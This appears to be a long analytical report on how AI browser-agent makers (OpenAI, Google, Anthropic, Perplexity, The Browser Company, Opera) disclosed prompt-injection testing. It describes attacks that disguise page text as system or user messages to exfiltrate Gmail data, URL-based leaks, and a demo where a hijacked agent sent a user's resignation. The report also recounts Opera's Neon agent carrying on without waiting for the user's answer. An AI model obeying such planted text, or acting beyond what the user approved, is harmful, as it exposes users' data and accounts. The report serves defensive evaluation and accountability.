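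OpenAI also gave users mixed advice on supervising the agent. At the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said of agent mode, "You can watch it or you don't have to," as reported in Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). In its launch post, OpenAI recommended monitoring the agent to reduce the risk of attacks.

A day later, OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, gave more detail on social media. He called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and recommended logged-in mode only for well-defined tasks on very trusted sites. He described extensive red-teaming for the launch and systems for blocking new attack campaigns quickly, but gave no success rates. Willison (2025) quoted the statement at length in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. He welcomed it as the fullest account so far, but complained that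 the launch post had deferred to the July card on his main question.

Willison has a more basic objection, which also applies to system cards. He argues that 99 per cent is a failing grade in security, because a motivated attacker will find the remaining 1 per cent. If he is right, a good score could give users false confidence. Anthropic's results support him on persistent attackers. But published rates still help people choose between products and settings, because an agent that resists nearly all data-theft attempts is safer than one that resists two thirds of them. Willison himself relied on a published rate when he criticised Claude for Chrome.

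OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two months after the launch, described the company's testing of Atlas. OpenAI had trained a model to attack the browser agent, test its attacks in a simulation and learn from the results. The model found a new class of successful attacks. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users, but warned that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

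This is strong evidence of serious safety work on the product itself, but it came without an attack success rate from before or after the update. Users therefore could not tell whether the retraining had prevented a tenth of the attacks or nearly all of them. Anthropic had published such a comparison a month earlier.

In August 2026, OpenAI updated the system card for GPT-5.6 with new figures. Instructions hidden in outside content succeeded between 2.94 and 3.77 per cent of the time in OpenAI's own test environments, depending on the version, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Atlas closed six days after the update.

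### When the label stops being a reason

The table shows what a reader could learn about each agent on the day of its release.

| Release | Who could use the agent | Main limits described | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariner, December 2024 | Trusted testers | Active tab only, confirmation before some sensitive actions | None |
| Mariner, May 2025 | US subscribers to AI Ultra | The user can stop the agent or take over | None |
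| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Permission for each site, confirmations, blocked types of site | 11.2% in the main test, with safeguards |
| Atlas agent mode, October 2025 | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers | Logged-out mode, pauses on sensitive sites, no downloads or code | None for Atlas, only the July results for ChatGPT agent |

Provisional status does not seem to explain the missing results, because the wider releases would then have come with more results. Anthropic's pilot was much smaller than the launch of Atlas, yet it was the only one of the four releases with a measured failure rate for the product itself.

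Secrecy does not explain the gap well either. In the July card, OpenAI withheld the details of successful attacks to avoid helping future attackers, but still published how often attacks worked. The worry about outdated figures is more reasonable, but a developer can address it by dating each result and later replacing it, as Anthropic did.

The prototype argument is most convincing while a developer chooses the testers, because the developer can brief them privately and withdraw the agent if something goes wrong. It no longer holds once anyone can buy access, because ordinary customers can rely only on the public documents. Mariner reached that point in May 2025 and Atlas on its first day. Claude for Chrome reached it in November 2025, when Anthropic opened the extension to every Max subscriber and published new test results.

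A stricter standard would require developers to publish safety results as soon as an agent enters anyone's real accounts. Google would then have had to provide them to its first testers in December 2024. That is a lot to ask of an early experiment, but Anthropic met the standard for prompt injection by publishing results in a blog post when its preview had 1,000 users.

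## Safety testing published after launch: Perplexity Comet

Trail of Bits, a security firm hired by Perplexity, showed in April 2025 that a malicious web page could make the Comet browser's AI assistant hand over a user's Gmail messages. Perplexity began selling Comet three months later. Trail of Bits published its account of the work on 20 February 2026, more than seven months after the launch.

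Outsiders now know that Comet underwent a serious safety test and what the results were, whereas they can only guess how thoroughly Google tested Project Mariner. But Comet's first customers had to decide whether to trust the agent before this information was published.

### What the first customers could read

Comet went on sale on 9 July 2025 as part of a $200-a-month plan, PPC Land reported. Launch coverage was largely about what the assistant could do. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it worked from a sidebar and could automate a wide range of browser actions. Perplexity promised it would speed up online shopping and research, according to the same report. Johnivan (2025), in *AI-Powered Browser Comet From Perplexity Launches ‘To Amplify Our Intelligence’*, described the browser as built "on a foundation of privacy".

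Perplexity's privacy claims were mostly about where data is stored. Comet keeps passwords and similar data on the user's device and sends Perplexity's servers only what a task requires, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025). This limits the data that Perplexity holds and that a thief could steal from its servers. It helps much less against prompt injection, because an agent in a signed-in browser can read the user's inbox without the password.

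In October, Perplexity made Comet free. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity’s Comet Browser Now Available to All* quoted the company's slogan, "The internet is better on Comet", and reported that the limited release had drawn millions to the waiting list. By then, outsiders had published some information about security flaws. A week after the free release, a United Nations University review noted that Perplexity had acknowledged some vulnerabilities and said it had deployed fixes, but that experts still saw risks in the underlying design.

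A November update to Comet's assistant gave users more control. Comet began to show each click and scroll in a side panel. It also asked users whether they wanted to browse for themselves, let the agent browse once, or let it act whenever it saw an opportunity, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. The agent now needed permission before logging in to a site or buying something. A new homepage panel, Privacy Snapshot, let users bar the agent from particular websites or switch off its actions on the web altogether. Barring the agent from a webmail site would have removed much of the danger that the auditors found in April, but the audit was still private, so users had less reason to think of doing it.

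In July 2026, a year after the launch, Perplexity expanded its privacy notice to state explicitly that Comet collects browsing history, local data and usage patterns, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas also recorded that Perplexity added separate terms for Comet and for AI agents to its contracts with business customers during 2026.

### The audit of April 2025

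Trail of Bits audited Comet's AI-powered browsing features. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes an assistant that could read the open page and the browsing history, and could operate the browser much as a person would.

The auditors began with a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker might want and how they could get it. They divided Comet into two zones: the user's computer, which held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools moved data between the zones by fetching web pages, controlling the browser and searching the user's history. An attacker who could influence those tools might take private data from sites where the user was signed in, or act in the user's name.

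The auditors then found four ways to exert that influence. Each disguised text on a web page as something the assistant tended to follow: directions for summarising the page, a security check, a message from the system, or a message from the user. Using these techniques alone or in combination, the auditors built five working attacks. In all five, when a user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

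Summarising a page is one of the most common tasks people give a browser's AI, and it seems harmless because it only involves reading. A user following the usual advice to supervise purchases and outgoing email might not have thought to supervise this task.

One of the attacks worked only with a particular wording. After the auditors made trivial corrections to the text, the assistant recognised it as a fraud and ignored it. A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, since a slightly different version might succeed. Trail of Bits did not publish a success rate across many versions, or the number of attempts each attack took, so the audit shows that the theft was possible but not how reliably an attacker could have managed it.

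It ends with five recommendations for any company that builds AI into a product:

- Draw up a threat model that covers the AI from the first day of the project.
- Treat the developer's instructions, the user's requests and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different rules for each.
- Build a library of prompt injections, including attacks with several steps, and test the system against it regularly.
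- Give the agent only the permissions it needs for its main job.
- Validate and monitor whatever the AI reads, as with any other untrusted input.

The fourth step is the most awkward for Comet, because broad access to the user's accounts is much of what Perplexity was selling. The advice is general, so it does not show which of these steps Perplexity had already taken by April 2025.

### Whether Perplexity fixed the flaws before launch

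The best evidence that Perplexity fixed the problems before releasing Comet is a statement from its security lead, Kyle Polley, which the auditors quoted in their post. He said their work had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

Nobody has published the details needed to check that claim. The post does not give the fix for each of the five attacks, and it reports no second round of tests. For Perplexity's response, Trail of Bits refers readers to a company blog post and a research paper. The paper explains a general defence against prompt injection but does not show what Perplexity had changed by 9 July.

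There is also some reason to doubt that the fixes addressed the weakness shared by the five attacks Perplexity knew about, which was that the assistant could mistake a page's text for an instruction. In August 2025 Brave disclosed a flaw in Comet that also began with a request to summarise a page. According to The Decoder, attackers could have used it to steal email addresses and one-time passwords. This doesn't prove Polley wrong, because Perplexity may have blocked all five attacks and still left users exposed to others that exploited the same weakness.

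### Perplexity's layers of defence

Perplexity described four layers of defence in its post on mitigating prompt injection. According to Evoke Security's summary (2025), two of them involve the user. Comet asks for confirmation before important actions, such as sending an email, changing a calendar or placing an order, and notifies the user if it detects something suspicious.

Confirmation prompts would have stopped the auditors' attacks only if Comet had treated sending text to an unfamiliar website as an important action. It is also unclear how often Comet asked for confirmation. The AI Agent Index notes that its annotators had not seen Comet ask for approval, although they may have used a version from before the November update.

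Perplexity explained the automatic part of its defence in much more detail. *BrowseSafe*, published by Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues on 25 November 2025, describes a system that screens web content before the agent relies on it. The team, which included researchers from Perplexity and Purdue University, also released the model and the test data.

Developers first mark every agent tool that could return untrusted content, including tools that fetch web pages, emails, calendar entries and uploaded files. When the agent uses a marked tool, the system takes the raw content and removes any AI-written summaries or notes, since an attack may already have influenced them.

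A classifier then checks the raw content for planted instructions. The researchers built it by further training Qwen3, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, for this task. The classifier splits a long page into chunks, checks them in parallel and rejects the whole page if it finds an attack in any chunk. For borderline cases, the researchers proposed a second check by a slower, more capable model.

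If the classifier finds an attack, the agent receives a short explanation in place of the page, so that it can change course and tell the user. The explanation leaves out the text of the attack because the agent might still follow it.

Speed largely determined this design. The classifier takes less than a second and runs while the main model plans its next step, so the user hardly notices it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the general models in the researchers' comparison, took 23 to 36 seconds a page, which is far too slow for a task that may involve dozens of pages.

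Zhang and colleagues stated that the system did not cover attacks hidden in images. This was a significant gap for Comet, because a month earlier Brave had disclosed an attack that used barely visible text in screenshots, as PPC Land reported.

### The test pages and the results

To train and test the classifier, the researchers built a dataset called BrowseSafe-Bench. They generated realistic web pages from 100,000 anonymised tool results from a browser agent with millions of users, then planted attacks in some of the pages. The dataset has 14,719 pages, 3,680 of them for testing. It covers three styles of wording and 11 types of attack, from crude commands to requests in another language.

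The researchers also added harmless material that resembles an attack, such as hidden form fields and comments in a page's code. These distractions lowered average accuracy across more than 20 models from 90.2 per cent on pages with none to 81.2 per cent on pages with three.

BrowseSafe achieved an F1 score of 0.904, against 0.863 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.855 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The gap overstates BrowseSafe's advantage, because only BrowseSafe had trained on pages from the dataset used in the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that most of the other models would match or beat it with the same training. In a separate experiment, they trained BrowseSafe without certain placements of the attack on the page, and its score fell to 0.788 when tested on those placements. Real attackers can choose new placements, so this lower score may better reflect how BrowseSafe would handle their attacks.

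### What an F1 score measures

An F1 score combines two measures of a classifier. Recall is the share of attacks that it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

BrowseSafe had a recall of 0.841 and a precision of 0.978, which give an F1 score of 0.904. At those rates, if it checked 1,000 pages containing attacks and a similar number of harmless pages, it would catch 841 attacks and miss 159. It would also raise about 19 false alarms, so 841 of its 860 alarms would be correct.

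BrowseSafe missed 15.9 per cent of attacks. The Decoder reported that nearly 10 per cent get past it, based on a "detection rate of 91 percent" that matches the classifier's F1 score, not the share of attacks it stops. The article's figure of 35 per cent for an older classifier, PromptGuard-2, also matches an F1 score, and that classifier caught only about 21 per cent of attacks.

Even the correct miss rate doesn't measure how often attackers hijack Comet, because the main model may not follow the attacker's instructions after a miss. If it follows them in 2 per cent of the 159 missed attacks, about three of the original 1,000 attacks succeed. If it follows them in half, about 80 succeed, or about 40 if a confirmation step stops half of those. BrowseSafe's F1 score is 0.904 in all three cases. Only an agent-level evaluation could show which case is closest to Comet.

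The score also depends on how common attacks are. If a million pages of ordinary browsing included 100 with an attack, the classifier would catch about 84 of them. At the researchers' target of false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless pages, it would also wrongly flag about 10,000 pages. Its F1 score would then be below 0.02, even though the classifier itself had not changed.

Perplexity cannot simply make the classifier stricter, because that would cause more false alarms. If an agent reads 50 harmless pages during a task, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, the task has a 39 per cent chance of being needlessly interrupted at least once. The researchers suggested that a system that recovers gracefully from false alarms could accept them on 5 or even 10 per cent of pages, and would catch many more attacks.

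### Attacks from live websites

In October 2026 Perplexity's researchers published a follow-up, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), that fills some of these gaps. They collected pages that a browser agent in public use, presumably Comet, had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They assembled 38,675 pairs, each containing a page with an attack and the same page without it. In 32,187 of the pairs, the attack came from a live website, which shows that prompt injection was no longer limited to research demonstrations.

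The collection process also suggests how common false alarms were in practice. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added others that matched suspicious patterns, removed duplicates, and had three leading language models vote on whether each page contained an attack. Only 58,036 pages passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, only about a tenth of its alarms would have been correct. That is far below a precision of 97.8 per cent, though the vote may have been too strict and the classifier may have differed from the one in the 2025 paper.

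Chen and colleagues then tested whether models that can spot an attack also resist it. They asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74 per cent of cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it also identified the page as an attack when asked. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both recognised and obeyed the attack on nearly 20 per cent of pages, compared with 2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Detection scores may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves.

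On a sample of 1,024 tasks, the attacks succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time in their original form. When an automated attacker was allowed up to 64 attempts at each task, revising the text after every failure, success rates rose to 31 per cent against Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and between 79 and 95 per cent against five other models. Corrupting a model's answer was easier than making the model change something, such as a file or a message. Attacks aimed at making such changes succeeded 8 per cent of the time against Sonnet 5.

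Comet's users needed figures like these in 2025, but these describe language models in a test environment. They don't give a hijack rate for Comet, whose own safeguards might stop many of these attacks. The new work also extended the defence to images with a small classifier for screenshots, which scored 0.933 and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of harmless pages.

None of this research was specific to Comet's mobile versions. Perplexity released the Android app on 20 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025). The audit took place seven months earlier, so it cannot have covered the finished app.

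### What became public, and when

| Date | What became public | What it told users about the agent's safety |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Launch to subscribers on the $200 plan | Features and privacy claims |
| August 2025 | Brave's first disclosure | A hostile page could expose email addresses and one-time passwords |
| October 2025 | Free release | By then, Perplexity had acknowledged some flaws and said it had fixed them |
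| By November 2025 | Perplexity's post on mitigating prompt injection | Four layers of defence |
| November 2025 | Assistant update and Privacy Snapshot | Visible actions, permission for logins and purchases, blocked sites |
| 25 November 2025 | BrowseSafe paper, model and dataset | How often a classifier spots attacks on test pages |
| 20 February 2026 | The audit of April 2025 | Five attacks on Gmail data, with no success rates or list of fixes |
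| July 2026 | Expanded privacy notice | Comet collects browsing history, local data and usage patterns |
| October 2026 | BrowseSafe++ paper | Attacks found on live websites, and how often they work on 15 language models |

The audit was done before any other safety work in the table but was one of the last to be published. It came out on the day the University of Cambridge announced the AI Agent Index's results, too late to be included in Comet's entry.

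Describing working attacks while the flaws were open would have helped criminals, and coordinated disclosure exists to give a company time to fix flaws first. That was Perplexity's one good reason to wait, but it no longer applied on 9 July if the company had fixed the flaws before launch, as Polley said. If some were still open, customers needed the warning even more.

A better argument for delay is that the techniques might have worked on other companies' products, since Trail of Bits wrote that the vulnerabilities were not unique to Comet. That could justify withholding the details for longer, but Perplexity could still have told its first customers that auditors had extracted Gmail messages through a simple page summary, and that it was safer to stay signed out of email while using the assistant.

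## Security bulletins in place of safety evaluations: Dia

Dia's users had a page for security notices six days after the browser's general release, while Perplexity's customers waited more than seven months for an account of Comet's audit. The Browser Company also offered a bug bounty, yearly outside audits and an auditor's report on its data controls, which is most of what a careful software company provides. Such documents work well for browser bugs but are much less useful for judging an AI that reads email and fills in forms.

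### When Dia became an agent

In June 2025 The Browser Company had a fair reason not to publish an agent system card for Dia, which was hardly an agent. TestingCatalog reported that the beta could not yet click buttons or fill in forms on web pages. TechRadar's *AI comes to the URL with a new web browser* likened Dia's AI to most other chatbots. It could summarise an article, write code or help with an email, but the user still had to do the rest on the page.

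Journalists were using the label by the general release in October, for example in BGR's *AI Agentic Browser Dia Is Now Available To Download*. They were slightly early. According to Dia's release log, the browser gained its ability to act in stages:

- October 2025: version 1.1.0, the first update after the general release, added tools for Gmail, Google Calendar and web forms.
- November 2025: version 1.4.0 let the AI open and close tabs.
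- December 2025: version 1.9.0 let the AI decide for itself when to use Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack or the user's tabs.
- October 2026: version 1.55.0 added an optional setting that automatically connects Dia to supported apps where the user is logged in.

Dia is best counted as an agentic browser from the release of its October 2025 tools. The Browser Company's *What's New in Dia v1.1.0* described an AI that could draft emails, prepare calendar invitations and fill in forms with details such as the user's name and job title. Filling in a form is acting on a web page, even if the user submits it.

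The December change was less visible but may have mattered as much for security. Until then, a user typed "@Gmail" to bring the inbox into a conversation. Afterwards the model could do this on its own, so private email could enter a conversation in which the user had never mentioned it. Later, Dia could also edit content in other companies' services. In an undated issue of The Browser Company's *Dia Weekly*, an employee described asking Dia to update a team's Notion project tracker with meeting notes.

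The Browser Company's reason for having no agent-level evaluation was therefore sound in June 2025 but no longer applied by the end of October. Even in June it was incomplete, because an assistant that only reads web pages can still leak data, as the company learned from one of its own features.

### Audits, a bounty and a SOC 2 report

The Browser Company's security page, *Keeping Dia Secure*, commits the company to a full outside assessment each year and extra reviews of new or high-risk features. The assessors review code, analyse the architecture and test for exploits. The company also runs a bug bounty through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, and lists the Google functions it has switched off in Chromium, the open-source browser engine Dia is built on.

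This is decent evidence of security work, but the company does not name the assessors or say whether they attack the AI. It promises to publish notable findings "when appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. In *Dia Browser Agent Security Risks*, the security firm Adversa AI says it found no public report of red-teaming on the browser's AI. For Comet, by comparison, descriptions of five successful attacks are public.

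The Browser Company also has a SOC 2 Type II report, according to Adversa AI. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on a service company's controls over its systems and customer data, such as who can reach the data and how staff respond to a breach. For a Type II report, the auditor tests whether those controls worked over a period, usually several months, not just whether they looked adequate on one date.

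Such a report gives a business sending its employees' browsing data to Dia's servers some assurance that staff at Dia's maker cannot freely read the data and that the maker keeps records of access. But the auditor tests the controls that the maker has described. Unless those include the AI's resistance to instructions planted in web pages, the maker could receive a clean report even if its browser followed every planted instruction it encountered.

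Adversa AI may have given Dia's SOC 2 report credit for more than it covers. It gave Dia two points out of three for monitoring, citing the report and regular audits, while noting that business customers had no alerts or monitoring of their own by default. Dia's overall score of 3.21 out of 10 is also hard to interpret, because Adversa AI's profile labels it "Critical" at the top and "low composite risk" further down.

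### The full-screen notice

The Browser Company opened its bulletin page on 15 October 2025. In the first post of *Our latest updates on Security* (2025), the company's head of security named prompt injection and the AI model supply chain among the new problems that an AI browser brings. The company said it would post when users or administrators needed to act, and would give the severity, the affected versions and the fix.

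That policy suits bugs in an app, because users are safe only once they update, but it suits AI behaviour less well. Dia's models run in the cloud, so the company can often change a model, prompt or filter without asking users to install anything. Under a strict reading of the policy, a serious weakness in the AI could appear and disappear without a notice. However, the company also promised highlights of its work on hardening the browser, which leaves it room to say more.

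A November 2025 notice, which shows the format at its best, describes a flaw in Dia's full-screen mode. Browsers normally display a short message when a website fills the whole screen, because the real address bar disappears. Dia sometimes failed to show this message, so a malicious site could fill the screen after a single click and draw a fake address bar. This might convince users that they were on their bank's site.

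Users could learn from the notice and the matching public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-13132* (2025), that the flaw affected every version before 1.6 and that updating would remove it. Its severity score was 7.4 out of 10, which is high on the standard scale. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when the flaw became public on 21 November. The Browser Company appears to set such scores itself. In its *Security Bulletin* (2025), the company called the rating of a flaw in its Arc Search app an internal assessment and asked readers to consider how far the rating applied to them.

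The same update also changed the AI's defences. The Browser Company's *What's New in Dia v1.6.0* promised "stronger injection detection" and fewer false safety errors. Users could find out exactly which versions had the full-screen bug, but the company gave no detection rate from before or after the change and no number of false alarms.

This difference comes partly from the problems themselves. A given version either includes the message or doesn't, and an engineer can confirm the fix in a minute. Resistance to prompt injection varies in degree and may change when a supplier updates its model, so an accurate notice in the same format would have to list all versions as affected and offer no complete fix.

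A second Dia notice followed the pattern of the first. *CVE-2025-15032* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let an attacker imitate a trusted site's name in a window title. The flaw affected versions before 1.9.0, which the company had released in December. It became public on 16 January 2026.

Conventional security work still protects an agent's users. According to Dia's release log, an engine update in June 2026 fixed 429 vulnerabilities, a record number. The same version of Dia began reading web pages in a separate process to improve security against malicious content. That probably helps most against pages that exploit bugs in the code that reads them, but it would do little about a page whose text gets the model to misbehave.

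### A feature that leaked through web addresses

The company's most informative disclosure about Dia's AI concerns a feature for fetching web pages. A web address can contain data, and OpenAI noted in a post about the same problem that websites commonly log the addresses people request. If a planted instruction gets an assistant to put private data into an address and open it, the data leaves as soon as the request goes out, even if the user doesn't click, submit or send anything.

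AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, summarises what happened and credits Dia with the report. Attackers could have used the feature to extract sensitive information. The company first tried to detect such attacks, but this failed. It then removed the feature and redesigned it around where each address came from. Dia now rejects addresses that an attacker has constructed, according to Adversa AI.

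AVID and Adversa AI do not list the sources that Dia trusts, but Anthropic's version of the idea shows how such a rule can work. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) explains that Claude's fetching tool may open only exact addresses that the user has entered or that Anthropic's search tool has returned. If a hostile page fools the model into composing an address that contains a line from the user's email, ordinary code blocks the request because neither the user nor the search tool supplied that address.

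### Why a rule differs from a detection rate

A detector's success depends on what the attack looks like. Perplexity's classifier, for example, missed about 16 per cent of the attacks in its makers' own test. An address rule works even if nobody recognises the attack, because the model cannot have written private data into an address that existed before the model saw the data.

OpenAI describes the general principle in terms of sources and sinks. An attacker needs both a way to influence the AI (a source) and an ability that becomes dangerous when misused (a sink). Detection tries to block the source, which in a web browser means checking an endless supply of pages. A provenance rule instead blocks one sink. Google applies a similar principle to whole sites by limiting where Chrome's agent may go.

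Outsiders can also test a rule more conclusively than a detector. One forbidden address that gets through proves that the rule or its code is faulty, whereas one successful injection is consistent with a detection rate of 99 per cent. But the rule also blocks some addresses that an agent has good reason to compose, such as the next page of a list.

The assurance is strong but narrow, and it depends on how well the developer has chosen the trusted sources. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap, since closed, in the scope of Anthropic's rule. When Anthropic released the tool, it recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data, according to Willison (2025), in *Claude API*.

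Dia can also send data out through other actions. Samir Mody, the company's head of AI engineering, listed sending emails, scheduling events and opening websites as ways for a browser's AI to communicate with the outside world. An address rule covers only opening websites. For the other actions, and for filling in forms, the company relies on the user to review what the AI proposes.

In the conference talk *From Arc to Dia*, Mody (2025) said that The Browser Company can separate its own instructions from a page's text and mark that text as untrusted, but he accepted that prompt injections would still happen. He also described building evaluations and using them to refine features until they were good enough to release, so the company did test its AI's behaviour in some form. However, he gave no scores, and most of what he described concerned the assistant's quality, including its tone and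 the shape of its answers.

### Whether the flawed version reached users

The flawed fetching feature probably never reached the public, although the evidence is thin. Adversa AI says that the company's full account is on Dia's bulletin page and that the company removed the feature "pre-beta". If that means the June 2025 beta, only employees and any earlier testers could have been exposed, not the people invited to the beta. But "beta" could also mean a later trial of the feature in a browser people were already using.

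The AVID database record does not establish when the company fixed the issue. Its date, 4 March 2026, is when someone reported the issue to the database, possibly long after the fix. The record also includes the number 0.3.2, but this is probably the version of AVID's data format, not of Dia. Dia's release log mentions a "Read Links" step in November 2025, which may be the rebuilt feature.

If the flaw never reached anyone outside the company, users had nothing to install or change, and the company's policy did not require a bulletin. The company published one anyway, disclosing a risk, a safeguard that failed and the design that replaced it, all of which a system card should contain. The available summaries do not include figures such as how many attacks the company tried and how many its detector missed.

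### What Dia's documents cover

| Question for a system card | What a reader can learn about Dia |
|---|---|
| Which risks did the company consider? | Prompt injection, leaks through web addresses and the supply chain of AI models, among others |
| Which safeguards limit the AI? | A rule on web addresses, detection of injections and user review before certain actions |
| Do outsiders test the product? | Yes, every year, but not who they are, what they found or whether they attack the AI |
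| Is there a fix for a known bug? | Yes for the two window flaws, with the affected versions |
| How often does the AI follow planted instructions? | No figure |
| How much do the safeguards reduce that rate? | No figure |
| How often does it make harmful mistakes, such as entering the wrong details in a form? | No figure |
| How often does it act without the approval it should have sought? | No figure |
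| Which harmful requests does it refuse? | No test results |
| Did the risk grow as the AI gained new tools? | The month each tool arrived, but no tests from before and after |

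## Browsers built on other companies' models: Opera Neon and smaller products

Opera runs Neon's agent on language models from other companies, mainly OpenAI and Google. Unlike those two companies, Opera could excuse publishing no safety tests by saying that the models' developers have already published some. Most of the industry could use the same excuse, because nearly all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

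It works only if four things are true:

- The developer evaluated the model and published the results.
- The browser runs the same version of the model.
- The browser adds no important risks of its own.
- Readers can tell which model is running, so that they can find the right report.

### What Opera told its users

In its launch post of 30 September 2025, Opera (2025) advertised an agent that could shop, book and apply for jobs in a browser where the user was already logged in. Opera promised "greater safety, speed, and precision" than an earlier preview, and said users could watch the agent and take over. The post did not mention prompt injection.

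Opera described its safeguards three weeks later. According to Opera (2025), Neon analyses prompts for signs of an attack and will "generally" pause when a step such as a purchase or a download needs confirmation. It also keeps the agent away from high-risk sites such as banks. This block is the most dependable safeguard because it can limit damage even after an injection succeeds, but Opera did not list the sites it covers.

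The same post mentioned "numerous pen-tests", which are authorised attacks by testers, and two days later Opera said there had been hundreds. This is good evidence that Opera did safety work. But Opera did not publish how many of the attacks succeeded, and the AI Agent Index found no evaluation results for Neon.

Opera's help page *Neon browser AI* says that language models in the cloud plan the steps and the agent, Neon Do, carries them out in the user's own browser. Neon Do mostly sends the models a page's structure and text instead of screenshots. Passwords, card details and cookies stay on the user's device "as much as possible".

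In its terms of service, Opera (2025) wrote that people use Neon at their own risk and that it "will not necessarily ask for your permission at every step". Neon may also consent to the processing of personal data on the user's behalf. Opera told users not to give the agent their name, address or card details, but without these it would be hard to finish the shopping and job applications described in the launch post.

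It is unclear how reliably Neon pauses. The Verge tested it in October 2025, in a review that also appears as techyes' *Opera’s Neon shows just how confusing AI browsers still are*. Neon often asked the reviewers for feedback and then carried on without waiting for an answer. An Opera executive told them the company had disabled this kind of pause because it was not ready. The pause before a purchase may have worked separately. The AI Agent Index later recorded that users had to approve a plan before the agent started.

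Opera's documents are also inconsistent about how long it keeps chats. On its help page, Opera says it deletes them from its servers after 30 days. In its April 2026 privacy statement, Opera (2026) gives the period as 365 days. The help page is undated and probably older, but a user who read only that page would expect Opera to delete chats 11 months sooner than the privacy statement provides.

Opera has published little about Neon's security since the browser's first month. Opera's *Latest news* lists 16 posts about Neon up to August 2026. Only two are labeled "Security", both from October 2025. The nine posts after them cover features, models and availability.

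### The flaw reported through the bounty programme

One of the two security posts is about a flaw that Brave found. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* that a hostile page could make Neon's assistant open the user's Opera account page and send the email address there to an attacker. The user only had to ask for a summary of the hostile page.

Brave reported the flaw through Opera's bug bounty programme on 14 October. Opera said the system rejected the report because it lacked detailed written steps. Nobody at the company noticed the report until a routine check on 20 October. Brave had planned to publish the next day. Opera asked for a delay and deployed a fix within 11 hours of finding the report, which Brave confirmed worked.

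Opera called the flaw low-risk, partly because its own staff could reproduce the attack only 10 per cent of the time. That is a weak reason, because at that rate about 100 of every 1,000 users who asked for a summary of such a page would have had their email address exposed. Opera did not say how many attempts it made, so the true rate could be quite different. It also argued that the user had to visit a particular page and give the right command, but that command was only a request for a summary.

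Chaikin and Sahib warned that the same attack could have taken card details from a bank where the user was logged in. Opera's block should have prevented that if it covered the user's bank, but it would not have protected accounts on unblocked sites.

The flaw also exposed a limit of Neon's "Tasks", groups of tabs for separate projects. Opera said a Task works without access to information elsewhere in the browser, but an agent that can open a new page in a logged-in browser can reach information outside the Task, as it did here.

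Opera deserves credit for publishing the timeline, the success rate and its own mistake three days after the fix. The 10 per cent rate is also a measurement of Neon itself, which no model card could have supplied. But it covers only one attack, which Opera has since blocked, so it does not show how often other attacks would succeed.

### Which model is running

OpenAI and Google have both published tests of how well some of their models resist planted instructions, so the first condition is partly met. GPT-4.1 may be an exception. OpenAI released it in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. An early tester reported that Neon combined GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, according to TestingCatalog's *Opera launches its Agentic AI browser Neon to early testers*.

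The line-up has changed quickly since then. Benavides García wrote that Neon offered GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro by December 2025. A month later it had GPT-5.2, and its chatbot also offered models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, according to Opera's *Llama and QWEN* (2026). The current subscription page, Opera's *Neon, for you and your agents*, lists GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Fable and Opus, with no version numbers for the last two.

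These lists cover the whole browser, and Opera does not say which model runs Neon Do. On its help page, Opera says that pages used by Neon Do go to its own servers and OpenAI's, but in its privacy statement it says OpenAI or Google. Users can also connect a Google account, which gives Neon access to their calendars, contacts and documents. Opera sends that data to OpenAI or Google "depending on which AI model is available", so users cannot know in advance whose model will handle it.

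Opera could easily be more specific about which models it uses. DuckDuckGo's chat service also uses outside models, and the company's *What AI chat models are available?* lists nearly all of them by version, from GPT-5.4 mini to Claude Opus 5.5. Users can therefore look up the right model card, though model cards matter less for a chatbot than for an agent.

The risk can vary greatly with the choice of model. In the BrowseSafe++ tests by Chen and colleagues, adaptive attacks meant to make the model change something succeeded 29 per cent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 84 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests did not include Neon's safeguards, but they suggest that two similar tasks could carry very different risks if Neon sent one to OpenAI's model and the other to Google's.

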